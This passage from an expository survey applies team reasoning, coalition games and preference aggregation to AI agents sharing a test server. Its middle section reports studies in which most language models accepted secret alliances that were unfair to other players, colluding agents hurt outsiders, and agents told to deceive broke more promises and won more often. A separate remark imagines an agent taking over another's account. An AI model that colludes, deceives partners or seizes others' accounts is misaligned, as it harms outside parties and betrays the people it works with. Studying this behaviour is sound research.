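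In Bacharach's account, an agent reasons as a team when it happens to see the situation as a problem "for us" rather than "for me". It doesn't choose which way to see it, much as people don't choose whether they first see a duck or a rabbit in an ambiguous drawing. An agent is more likely to see a problem "for us" if, for example, the game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as general neglect of the server is worse than full maintenance. It is less likely to do so if it could gain by letting the others down, which is also true of the server. Bacharach used this to explain why typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas played anonymously for money.

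Sugden's theory gives the agent more choice. A person can decide to endorse team reasoning, but no standard of rationality can show that this decision is right, because a judgement about the best means to an end already assumes whose end it is. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that an agent can start from its personal goals and choose whichever unit, itself or the group, would best achieve them. Karpus and Gold see a problem with putting personal goals first in this way. On the server, an agent best achieves its personal goals if the other two act as a team and it does not.

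Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about assurance, meaning good reason to believe the others will do their part. Bacharach's team reasoner acts on the best plan given p, even if it will probably act alone. The server is an extreme case because each maintainer adds 3 to the total, which makes maintaining the best team plan at any p above 0. An agent in team mode therefore maintains even when it is almost certain that the other two will skip. If they do skip, it loses 1 and they gain 2 each.

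Sugden's team reasoner can commit itself in advance to team reasoning, but the commitment doesn't require it to act until it has reason to believe that the others have committed themselves too. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that comes into force only once enough countries have ratified it. Public promises can provide the assurance, and so can experience. If A has seen B and C maintain the server every week for months, it has some reason to expect them to continue. Agents without such a record might all be willing to act as a team and still do nothing.

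The two theories therefore imply different ways to get software agents to cooperate. Applying Bacharach's would mean changing how the agents see their situation, for instance through the prompt, while applying Sugden's would mean also giving them evidence about one another. An agent's language does not reliably show whether it is in team mode. An agent that writes about a "collective", as some did in 2026, may still be choosing based on its own payoff.

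### Imagining a joint mind

In "Imagined We" models, the members have to infer what the group wants, which Gold and Sugden's basic steps assume they already know. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) begins with an ideal case in which a single mind has all the members' information and directs them. No such mind exists, so each agent imagines one, with joint beliefs, desires and intentions based only on information that the members share. Each agent treats what the others do and communicate as evidence about what "we" want, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible goal, and then acts accordingly. The agents may imagine slightly different versions of this mind, and in the model they communicate to align them.

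Stacy and colleagues tested the model on two simulated agents in a grid of items with various shapes and colours. One agent, the signaller, knew which item was the target. Both agents earned 8 if either reached it, and both lost 1 for each step taken. The signaller could walk to an item, give up, or send a one-word signal naming a colour or a shape. It chose a signal by predicting how each one would change the imagined mind's goal, what its partner would then do, and how much that would be worth. The partner reasoned similarly, and favoured items that it could reach more easily than the signaller could, because otherwise the signaller would have walked to the target itself.

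With nine items in the grid, any signal was ambiguous. The Imagined We agents still achieved 71.5 per cent of the payoff that perfectly informed agents would have got. Stacy and colleagues compared them with two simpler models. In one, the partner interpreted signals without considering who was better placed to act, and the agents achieved 3.7 per cent. In the other, the agents divided up responsibility for the items but chose at random among truthful signals, and they achieved 19.4 per cent. These figures cover only the trials in which asking for help was the best choice. The agents had identical payoffs and assumed that each would cooperate, so the experiment shows the value of inferring a joint goal when there is one, but it didn't test agents whose goals only partly overlap.

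People observing a team also seem to interpret it this way. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot fetching a gem, and asked them which gem the team was after. A model that treated the pair as one agent with one plan made inferences very similar to theirs, with a correlation of 0.96. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a single mind would have no need to send itself instructions, but they defend the model as a useful simplification for an observer. The result doesn't show that the members of a team think of themselves as one agent.

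### What should the team want?

A team reasoner needs a team utility, but the theory alone doesn't determine one. Bacharach requires at least that a team prefer any Pareto improvement. On the server, this excludes plans in which no agent or only one maintains, because full maintenance would be better for all three. That leaves full maintenance and the three plans in which two agents maintain and the third skips. A modeller who saw A and B maintain while C skipped could still call this team reasoning by counting C's payoff five times in the team utility. That plan would then score 22 and full maintenance 21.

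The same trick works for any Pareto-optimal outcome, since a modeller can always give it the highest team payoff. A modeller could therefore describe exploitation as teamwork. This objection doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, where only "both Hi" is Pareto-optimal, but it does apply to most mixed-motive games.

Gold and Sugden's steps already provide part of the answer, because they require common knowledge of the team's objective. A team utility that favours C gives A and B no reason to maintain if only C has it in mind. The other replies restrict the utility function itself. Many writers use the average payoff, which treats every member alike and selects full maintenance on the server. But Karpus and Gold show that it can sacrifice one player to another. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, but if the first player defects while the second cooperates, the first gets 5 and the second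 gets 0. The average favours this outcome, at 2.5 against 2. Using the average also requires payoffs on a common scale, as a group weight does.

Sugden instead requires mutual benefit. Each member must get more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, and each member's participation must be necessary for those payoffs. The exploited player in Karpus and Gold's example gets 0 but could have guaranteed itself 1, so the outcome fails. On the server, an agent can guarantee itself 0 by skipping. When A and B maintain and C skips, all three get more than 0, but A and B would each get 1 without C's participation, so the plan seems to fail the second condition. Mutual benefit doesn't always single out one outcome. In Hi-Lo, "both Lo" also passes the test, because 1 is more than either agent can guarantee itself.

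Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas proposed a measure that does rank the outcomes. They rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 100, calculate each player's gain over its guaranteed level in each outcome, and select the outcome in which the smallest gain is largest. On the server, the smallest gain is 60 under full maintenance and 20 when two agents maintain, so the measure selects full maintenance. Multiplying B's payoffs by ten would not change the result. However, the scale depends on each player's best and worst possible outcomes, so adding a disastrous option that nobody would take can change the ranking of the other outcomes.

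Such restrictions answer the objection only if the theorist chooses one before seeing the results. Karpus and Gold review an experiment by Marco Faillo and colleagues with 11 matching games, in which the original team-reasoning prediction was the most common choice in seven. When one option paid the two players 9 and 10, another paid them 10 and 9, and a third paid both 9, 74 per cent of players chose the third, as predicted. When the first two options paid both players 10, only 18 per cent chose the third. They point out that the measure of mutual benefit would explain ten of the 11 games, because it excludes the third option in the second case but not in the first. That is an improvement, but it came from changing the team's goal after seeing the data. Karpus and Gold acknowledge that any experiment tests several hypotheses at once: whether people reason as a team, whether the situation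 is one in which they would, and whether the experimenter has correctly identified the team's goal.

A team utility doesn't specify how members may treat one another, even if they all accept it. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, argues that people can think of themselves as parts of one agent and still force each other to play their parts, much as a dictatorship can pursue a policy through officials who fight among themselves. If full maintenance is the best plan and C refuses, nothing in the team's objective prevents A from taking over C's account and doing C's share of the work with C's budget. Blomberg proposes that participants model themselves on the parts of a properly functioning body, which do not coerce one another. For software agents, a developer could get a similar result more directly by excluding coercive actions from the plans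 the team may consider.

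## Which coalitions form, and which hold together?

Team reasoning is a way to work out what each member of a given team should do. Coalition theory covers the earlier question of which groups agents would form if they could make binding agreements, and whether some members would do better by leaving. Coalition members coordinate their actions, but each can have its own reasons for joining.

### What a coalition can secure

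A coalition game assigns each possible coalition a value, which is the highest total payoff its members can secure by acting together. To calculate these values for the test server, we assume that all agents outside the coalition skip maintenance, which is the worst they can do to the coalition and also what a self-interested agent does on its own.

A single agent then secures 0, because it would lose 1 by maintaining the server alone. In a pair, each agent that maintains the server loses 1 and gives its partner 2, so both maintain it and the pair secures 2. All three together secure 9.

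These values don't determine who gets what. If gains are transferable, the members can divide the total however they like, for instance by passing each other computing budget or having their principals pay. If gains are non-transferable, the members can only choose from a list of payoff combinations. As a pair, A and B can get 1 each by both maintaining, 0 each by both skipping, or -1 for one and 2 for the other if only one maintains. Non-transferable gains are the safer assumption for agents with different principals, because their payoffs may have no common unit and an agent may not be allowed to spend its principal's money.

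### The core and the Shapley value

The core is the set of divisions from which no group of members can profitably break away. With transferable gains, a division of the 9 is in the core if every agent gets at least 0 and every pair gets at least 2 between them. An equal split of 3 each is in the core, since an agent that left alone would drop from 3 to 0, and a pair that left together would drop from 6 to 2.

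Many other divisions are also in the core. The condition on pairs only means that no agent can get more than 7, so a split of 7, 1 and 1 qualifies. The core tests for stability and has little to do with fairness, so B and C might resent this split even though they would get no more by leaving together.

Which outcomes are in the core also depends on whether the agents can pay one another. Suppose A and B maintain while C skips, which gives them 1, 1 and 4. Without payments this outcome is in the core, because A and B can't do better as a pair and C would lose by agreeing to full maintenance. If payments are possible, it is no longer in the core, because all three could maintain, A and B could each pay C 1, and everyone would be better off with 2, 2 and 5.

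The Shapley value gives one division of the coalition's value. Each agent receives the average amount by which its arrival raises that value, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In the server example, the first agent to join adds 0, the second adds 2 and the third adds 7. Each agent comes first, second and third equally often, so each receives the average, 3.

The calculation is more useful when the agents differ. Suppose C uses the server but has no permission to maintain it. A and B together still secure 2, but either of them with C secures only 1, and all three secure 6. C adds 0 if it joins first, 1 if second and 4 if last, so its Shapley value is the average, 5/3, and A and B get 13/6 each. Without payments C would receive 4, so this division requires C to give a total of 7/3 to A and B, which maintain the server. C still keeps a share because its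 own benefit from the server counts towards the total.

Calculating a Shapley value requires knowing what every possible coalition would have achieved, including those that never formed. If the agents supply these estimates, they have an incentive to exaggerate their own contributions. Anderson warned of the same problem in dividing credit during training.

### If the others carry on

The equal split is in the core only if an agent that leaves expects the other two to stop maintaining. But if A leaves and B and C stay together, they will carry on, because they get 1 each by doing so and 0 by stopping. A then gets 4 by skipping, which is 1 more than it had as a member.

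B and C can reason in the same way, so each of the three agents needs at least 4 to stay. That makes 12 in total, but there are only 9 to divide. Any division gives at least one agent less than 4, so the core is empty and side payments can't hold the full coalition together.

| What an agent that leaves expects the other two to do | What it expects to get | Needed to keep all three | Available | Full coalition |
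|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop maintaining | 0 | 9, split so that each pair gets at least 2 | 9 | can hold |
| Carry on as a pair | 4 | 12 | 9 | fails |

Game theorists call the first expectation the gamma assumption and the second the delta assumption. The server's payoffs are the same in both rows, so stability depends on what members expect the others to do after one leaves. B and C would benefit if A expected them to stop, but carrying out that threat would lower each of their payoffs by 1. The threat would be more convincing if the developer had programmed all three agents to stop as soon as one of them did.

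The pair, by contrast, is stable. Suppose A and B maintain while C skips. If A leaves, B won't maintain alone, so A's payoff drops from 1 to 0. If C joins, its payoff drops from 4 to 3. A and B could pay C the 1 it loses by joining, since full maintenance would raise their own payoffs by 2 each. But A would then have at most about 2.5, and could get 4 by leaving.

This analysis doesn't determine which two agents do the maintenance. Each prefers to stay out and let the other two do it, so all three may hold out and get nothing. An agent whose principal has forbidden it to do maintenance is in a strong position, because the other two know that waiting for it is pointless.

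Adding agents doesn't enlarge the stable coalition. If k agents maintain the server, each gets 2k - 3, and one that leaves gets 2k - 2 as long as at least two others keep maintaining it. Every coalition larger than a pair therefore loses members. With 45 agents on the server, two would maintain it and 43 would not, for a total payoff of 174, compared with 3,915 if all 45 maintained it.

A higher cost can make the full coalition more stable. If maintenance costs 5 instead of 3, three maintainers get 1 each. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the agent that left gets 0 instead of 1. This makes the expectation that everyone else will stop credible, so the full coalition holds, although it has only 3 to divide instead of 9.

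Concern for the group also helps hold a coalition together. At the original cost, leaving the full coalition raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the group's mean payoff by 1, so members with a group weight above 1/2 stay. Agents above this threshold also maintain without any agreement. Below it, the coalition shrinks to a pair unless the agreement includes a credible penalty for leaving.

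### Rankings and goals instead of numbers

Some coalition models don't require payoffs on a common scale. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to. The outcome is a partition, which places every agent in exactly one coalition, possibly alone. A partition is Nash stable if no agent would prefer to move by itself to another existing coalition or to be alone.

Nash stability ignores moves that several agents make together. When maintenance costs 5, for example, a pair gains nothing from the server, so no agent benefits from joining just one other. Three separate agents are therefore Nash stable, even though all three would gain by forming a single coalition. There may also be no Nash-stable partition. If A wants to work with B but B wants to work alone, A will keep joining and B will keep leaving.

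Hedonic games suit agents with different principals because they require neither payments nor a common unit of value. But they assume that each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. The server example breaks this assumption because, at the original cost of 3, an agent on its own gets 4 if the other two form a pair and 0 if they don't. The example would be closer to a hedonic game if each coalition ran its own server.

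Qualitative coalition games replace the ranking with goals. In the lectures *Multiagent Systems* (Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl, 2014), each agent has a set of goals and is satisfied if any one of them is achieved. Each coalition can bring about certain sets of goals, and it is successful if at least one of those sets includes a goal of every member. The lectures also describe coalition resource games, in which agents pool their resources and achieving a goal uses some of them up.

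Suppose the firm could buy a faster server or more storage for 4 units of budget each, and each agent has 2 units. Either purchase would satisfy A, but only the server would satisfy B and only the storage would satisfy C. A and B can pool their budgets to buy the server, and A and C can buy the storage. B and C can afford only one purchase, which would leave one of them unsatisfied. All three together could also make only one purchase, since they have 6 units and both would cost 8. Any successful coalition therefore includes A, which can choose B or C as its partner. If each agent had 3 units, the three could buy both and all be satisfied.

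Listing each agent's goals is the most direct way to represent partially shared goals, because the overlap between two agents is the set of goals on both their lists. It works well for tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. It can't express that C would like the storage a little and the server a lot, or that the burden of maintaining the server outweighs the benefit. Which coalitions form and hold together in the test server example depends on those amounts, so the model needs numerical payoffs. Each coalition's value also has to depend on what outsiders do.

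A single developer that owns all the agents may care less about stability than about the total value the agents produce. Nebel and colleagues describe this problem as a search for the partition whose coalitions have the highest combined value. Three agents can be partitioned in five ways, but ten can be partitioned in 115,975, so checking every partition soon becomes impractical. Adding up the coalitions' values can also give the wrong total when coalitions affect outsiders. If a pair is valued at 2 and an agent alone at 0, the partition that pairs A with B and leaves C alone appears to be worth 2, but the three agents actually receive 6.

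### Stability among language-model agents

A 2026 preprint tested whether language models form Nash-stable coalitions. Six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, had to group themselves to answer questions requiring mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition's value depended on the best score among its members in each subject, minus a coordination penalty that grew with its size, and the members shared this value equally. In each round, agents could compare their current coalition with the alternatives, and at most one agent moved. An episode ended when no agent chose to move, or after 30 rounds, in which case it counted as unstable.

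The researchers ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six ways of choosing a coalition. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, prompts an agent to consider the members' skills, the gaps and overlaps in those skills, the coalition's likely performance and how much effort coordination would take before stating its preference.

| How agents chose | Nash-stable episodes | Consistency of preferences | Accuracy of answers |
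|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | none reported | 0.58 |
| Highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

With the same prompt, groups running only Claude reached stability in 81.2 per cent of episodes, and groups running only Llama did so in 62.3 per cent. Mixed groups were more accurate than any single-model group. Stability fell as groups grew, from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

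The preprint attributes these results to consistency, meaning that agents give the same preference when asked again. Consistency almost perfectly predicted stability across the five methods for which the preprint measured both, but its measure of stability makes a close relationship likely. At the end of an episode, the researchers asked each agent three times whether it would prefer any other coalition, and took the majority answer. A partition therefore counted as stable if the agents said they would stay, even if some would have earned more elsewhere. An agent that consistently misjudged its own interests would have raised the stability score.

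There is some reason to suspect such misjudgements. In one of the preprint's examples, a strong agent is worth 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25. Together they are worth 0.63, or about 0.32 each, so the weak agent would gain by joining and the strong one by leaving. The six agents in the experiment used the same cost settings, and their scores in any subject differed by at most 0.16. At those costs, a pair would be worthwhile only if a partner more than doubled what an agent could cover. Yet the average coalition had about two members. Either the experiment rewarded complementary skills much more than the example did, or the agents' stated preferences didn't follow their payoffs.

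The theoretical guarantees are also narrow. The preprint proves that a stable partition exists, and that agents will reach one, if different payoffs are far enough apart for the agents to distinguish, their preferences don't change, and any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the combined value of all the coalitions. Every move then raises the total, which can't rise forever, so the agents eventually stop moving. The last condition rules out the conflict between private and group interest that makes mixed-motive games difficult. The test server violates this condition, because an agent that leaves the full coalition gains 1 while the total falls from 9 to 6.

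The tested models didn't meet the first condition either. The proof requires them to recognise the better option whenever payoffs differ by more than about 0.04, but their estimated margins of error were between 0.14 and 0.22. The preprint therefore gives only a lower bound, about 35 per cent, on the probability of reaching a stable partition. One factor in that bound, 0.90, comes from the same experiment that the bound is supposed to predict. If the theoretical value of 0.38 is used instead, the bound drops below 15 per cent, which is less than random grouping achieved.

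No outside group appears to have replicated the results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, presents the same line of work and repeats the rates of 73.2, 58.4 and 41.8 per cent, but attributes them to tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents instead of six. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the preprint found that stability declined steadily as groups grew. Given its rates for four and eight agents, groups of 16 would have to reach stability about 72 per cent of the time for a simple average to be 73.2. The thesis also gives a different guarantee, that the chance of stability is at least 1 minus the product of the number of agents and their error rate, minus a further term. With the thesis's error rate of 0.157 for GPT-4, this bound is below zero for seven or more agents. The thesis notes that Nash stability means only that no single agent would gain by moving,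 so a subgroup might still gain by leaving together.

The experiment shows fairly well that structured prompts make these models' preferences steadier. It is weaker evidence that the resulting coalitions would survive if real payoffs were at stake, and all three models date from 2024. *Decentralized Online Learning by Selfish Agents in Coalition Formation* (Cohen and Agmon, 2025) presents an algorithm that depends less on what agents say. Each agent learns from the payoff it receives, one observation per round, and the group approaches a Nash-stable partition. This requires many rounds of the same game, which agents on a one-off task won't have.

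### What alliances do to outsiders

On the test server, the agent outside the coalition does best, because it can't be shut out of the benefits. Members do better than outsiders when they can keep the gains for themselves or act against others. *Cooperate to Compete* and a study of secret alliances, both from 2026, give examples of this with language models.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models an alliance with one other player and told them it was secret and unfair to everyone else. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, but an alliance formed only if the chosen partner also agreed. When the alliance came with shared strategic advice, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner. Claude refused every time, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers and 5 per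 cent of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. A model's willingness to join a coalition therefore does not reliably predict how many coalitions will form.

The refusals depended on the wording. When the offer left out both the unfairness and the adversarial language, Claude accepted a private communication channel every time and shared advice about half the time. When the offer left out only the description of the advantage as unfair, Claude still refused both the channel and the advice every time. A hedonic game with a fixed ranking of coalitions can't represent this, because the same coalition moved from the bottom of Claude's ranking to the top when only its description changed.

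Zeng and Rudzicz then had four players with smaller open-weight models play a text version of Cleanup, in which players can also temporarily freeze one another. Without alliances, rewards were nearly equal, at 0.937 on the scale Radke and colleagues used, where 1 is complete equality. Equality fell to 0.670 when two of the four had a private channel, and to 0.786 when they had shared advice. The outsiders largely stopped cleaning the river, and their scores almost stopped growing. The experiment used three random seeds and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it shows that an alliance can harm outsiders in such a setting, but not how often alliances between stronger models would.

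*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in a game of conquest similar to Risk. Four players each try to capture two secretly assigned regions. Only the first to succeed wins, so any alliance must end before the game does. Players can privately promise to send troops or not to attack each other, but nothing enforces these promises.

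An agent excluded from all negotiation won 12.3 per cent of its games, compared with 22.2 per cent for an agent that could negotiate. The other three players could still make deals, so this difference measures the disadvantage of being excluded, not the value of negotiation to the group. Agents told to deal with a single partner won 16.7 per cent, but the difference between this and 22.2 per cent could be due to chance.

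The agents kept about 70 per cent of their agreements, although nothing forced them to. This is limited evidence that coalitions can hold together without binding contracts, because a promise not to attack is easy to keep when an agent has no reason to attack. Agents restricted to one partner kept 77 per cent. When the researchers told agents to deceive if necessary, the share of agreements kept fell to 62 per cent and the win rate rose to 32.7 per cent. In this game, at least, breaking promises helped agents win, because the other models continued to make deals.

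People kept 65 per cent of their agreements. The difference from the models was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 78 per cent. The difference between people and the average agent could easily have been due to chance, although O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable than the models.

Other experiments look at what a coalition agrees to do. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) uses language-model agents to represent Belgian parties negotiating a government. It traces each clause of their agreement to a party and its manifesto, then compares the clauses with the agreement the real parties adopted. According to the paper, clauses with a clear origin in a manifesto corresponded to what was adopted. This result is harder to interpret if the real agreement was in the models' training data. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) instead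 uses a language model as a mediator that drafts compromises people with different views might support. Such a mediator can help when members disagree about what to do together, but it would not solve the problem on the test server, where all three agents can see that full maintenance is better than none and each would still gain by leaving.

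## When can a coalition's goals and beliefs be combined into one?

Even a stable coalition has to choose between joint plans that its members rank differently. If one utility function and one set of probabilities could summarise all the members' goals and beliefs, an outsider could predict the coalition's choices by treating it as one agent, and a developer could build one agent to serve all the members. Whether such a summary exists depends mainly on whether the members agree about the facts.

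### Harsanyi's theorem

When they do agree, the summary takes a simple form. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered lotteries, which are options that lead to each outcome with a known probability. Everyone accepts the same probabilities. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each member ranks lotteries by the expected value of its own utility function.
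2. The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for some member, it is better for the group.

It follows that, apart from a constant that affects no choice, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

group utility = α × A's utility + β × B's utility + γ × C's utility

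and so on for larger groups, with a positive weight for every member. These weights belong to the group as a whole, unlike the group weight w, which describes how much one agent cares about the others. Harsanyi's original third premise required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that this is enough for a weighted sum, but that the weights need not then be positive.

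Their proof involves two people and some fruit, and it works equally well for agents A and B. Put each agent's utility on a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Let G(a, b) be the group's utility when A is at level a and B is at level b, and set G(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two lotteries, each of which depends on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | A gets a, B gets b | both get 0 |
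| Second lottery | A gets a, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets b |

In both lotteries, A has an even chance of a or 0, and B has an even chance of b or 0. Both agents are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. Since the group goes by expected utility, this means that

G(a, b) = G(a, 0) + G(0, b)

Next, suppose B's utility stays at 0. A is indifferent between getting utility a for certain and a lottery that gives A its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. B gets 0 either way, so the group must again be indifferent, and G(a, 0) = a × G(1, 0). By the same argument for B, G(0, b) = b × G(0, 1). The group's utility is therefore αa + βb, where α = G(1, 0) and β = G(0, 1).

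The proof assumes that any level for A can occur with any level for B. If some combinations are impossible, a weighted sum still exists, but more than one set of weights may fit. In the Hi-Lo game, for instance, both agents always get the same payoff, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 describe the same group as weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A group that counts C's payoff five times, as in the earlier example of exploitation described as teamwork, satisfies all three premises, as does a group that counts every agent's payoff equally.

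Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment either, because their effect depends on the scale chosen for each agent's utility, as does the effect of the group weight w. Harsanyi held that anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if they were comparing the members' utilities, even if such comparisons make no sense in themselves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons between members. If the agents' principals have no common unit of value, the weights must be set another way, such as by negotiation or by a developer's decision.

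According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the economist Amartya Sen also argued that the theorem has little to do with ethics. A utility function that predicts choices between lotteries reflects the agent's attitude to risk, so it need not measure how well off the agent is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. The criticism matters less to someone who only wants to predict what a coalition will do.

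The second premise, that the group maximises expected utility, is also open to doubt. Suppose A and B both want the last free processor, and the group gives them equal weight. An expected-utility group is indifferent between giving it to A, giving it to B and tossing a coin, because the coin's value is the average of two equal numbers. A group that wants to give both a fair chance would prefer the coin, which would break an axiom of expected-utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond among those who reject these axioms. The two lotteries in the proof raise a similar problem. If a and b are equal, the first lottery always leaves the agents equally well off and the second never does, yet the group has to be indifferent between them.

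Coalitions that decide by veto or by bargaining may have no such ranking. The premises also require that every member can compare any two lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop that requirement and get a set of weighted sums for the group instead of just one.

### When members disagree about the facts

So far the agents have agreed on every probability. Suppose A and B have to divide one unit of computing time tomorrow, and each values its share in proportion to the share's size. A thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, and B thinks it is 0.1. The weather doesn't affect their work, but they can bet on it. If they split the time equally, each gets 0.5. If A gets all of it when it rains and B gets all of it when it doesn't, each expects 0.9, so both prefer the bet.

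Suppose a single agent replaces them, with one probability of rain, p, and fixed weights α for A and β for B. If α is larger than β, this agent does best by giving A everything whatever the weather. If β is larger, it does best by giving B everything. If the weights are equal, it values every division the same. It never ranks the bet strictly first, because it would have to favour A in rain and B in dry weather, and its weights don't change with the weather. It may still prefer the bet to an equal split. With p = 0.9, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the bet is worth 0.82 and the equal split 0.5, but giving A everything is worth 0.9.

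Combining A and B into one agent directly conflicts with unanimity if some of the time can go unused, because A's share can then change without affecting B's. A is indifferent between one extra minute if it rains and nine extra minutes if it doesn't. B gets the same either way, so unanimity requires the group to be indifferent too, and p must be 0.9 unless α is 0. By the same reasoning, B's preferences require p to be 0.1 unless β is 0. Since p can't be both, the combined agent has to ignore either A or B.

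Mongin (2015) describes the general result in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. It assumes that the members and the group all follow Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which an agent's preferences reflect its utilities and its own probabilities. If the members' utilities and probabilities differ enough, a group that respects their unanimous strict preferences must take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If the group must also adopt one member's strict preference whenever no other member objects, no group ranking meets these conditions.

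Agreement on a set of probabilities may not be enough either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for members who share such a set, using a variant of the unanimity condition.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by extending Harsanyi's indifference condition in a different way, which makes the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its beliefs a weighted sum of their beliefs. In the rain example, a group with equal weights would assign rain a 0.5 chance and value both the bet and the equal split at 0.5. It would have one set of beliefs and one utility function, but it would be indifferent between two options that both members rank the same way.

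### Shifting weight to the better forecaster

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the members' beliefs separate instead of combining them. Two parties, A and B, have different goals and beliefs and jointly commission a machine. They want it to follow a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better by both parties' own estimates. Because the machine can choose at random between policies at the start, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises α × A's expected utility + β × B's expected utility for some pair of weights α and β, where each party's expected utility is calculated from its own probabilities.

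A party's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by the probabilities that party assigns. Once the machine has made an observation, it can only affect the part of each average that belongs to that observation. It therefore maximises

α × A's probability for the observation × A's expected utility given the observation + the same product for B

In effect, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happened. In the rain example, if the weights start equal, after rain they are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B, so the machine gives everything to A. In dry weather it gives everything to B. This is the bet both parties wanted, and it is the best policy for any starting weight on A between 0.1 and 0.9. If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights always change by the same factor,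 so the policy reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

A fixed-weight agent with equal weights could also carry out the rain bet, since it is indifferent between all divisions and could break ties to match the bet. Critch's own example rules out this use of ties. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27. With fixed weights, the robot halves the cake whenever Alice has between a third and two thirds of the weight, which gives each of them 20. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch proves that every fixed-weight policy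 is worse for at least one of them than allocating the cake by colour.

Small differences in forecasting compound over time. If twenty events occur, and A gave each a probability of 0.6 while B gave each 0.5, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of about 38. B's goals then have very little weight, even though the goals themselves haven't changed.

One can still describe the machine as a single agent, but with strange beliefs. The agent believes that either A is right about both how the world works and which goals to pursue, or B is right about both, but it doesn't know which. For this agent, rain is evidence about whose goals to pursue. Critch calls the variable that links the two questions a fiction. Anyone who modelled the coalition with one fixed utility function would see its goals drift with the evidence and might wrongly conclude that its members had changed their minds.

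Critch acknowledges the result's limits. Serving only A is also Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to negotiate the starting weights, and they may have reason to misreport their beliefs or goals. The result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. The agreement has to be binding, because whoever loses the first few bets will want to renegotiate.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

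Mongin objects to counting agreement of this kind at all. He calls it *spurious unanimity* when people share a preference but not their reasons for it. His example is a plan to build a bridge from a poor country to a fast-developing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it hopes and expects that the goods and people it brings in will sweep away an old way of life. The other group wants the old way of life to survive, and supports the bridge because it expects only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that a neutral decision-maker can draw reasons only from the members' own reasons, which conflict here, so their agreement is no reason either to build the bridge or to reject it.

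The rain bet has the same structure. A and B disagree about the weather and about who should have the computing time, and the two disagreements cancel out. Under any single estimate of the chance of rain, the agents' expected shares add up to 1, as they do under an equal split.

The cake bet looks worse because it gives Alice and Bob a combined expected utility of 30, whatever the true chance of red, compared with 40 if they each take half the cake. They agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong about that chance. If the true chance is between a third and two thirds, both would do better with half the cake.

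Whether this counts against Critch's policy depends on who is making the decision. If two firms are negotiating over a jointly owned agent, the bet may be necessary for them to cooperate, and neither firm is obliged to protect the other from the consequences of the other's forecasts. A single developer that runs both A and B has no reason to settle bets between them and would do better to find out why their forecasts differ.

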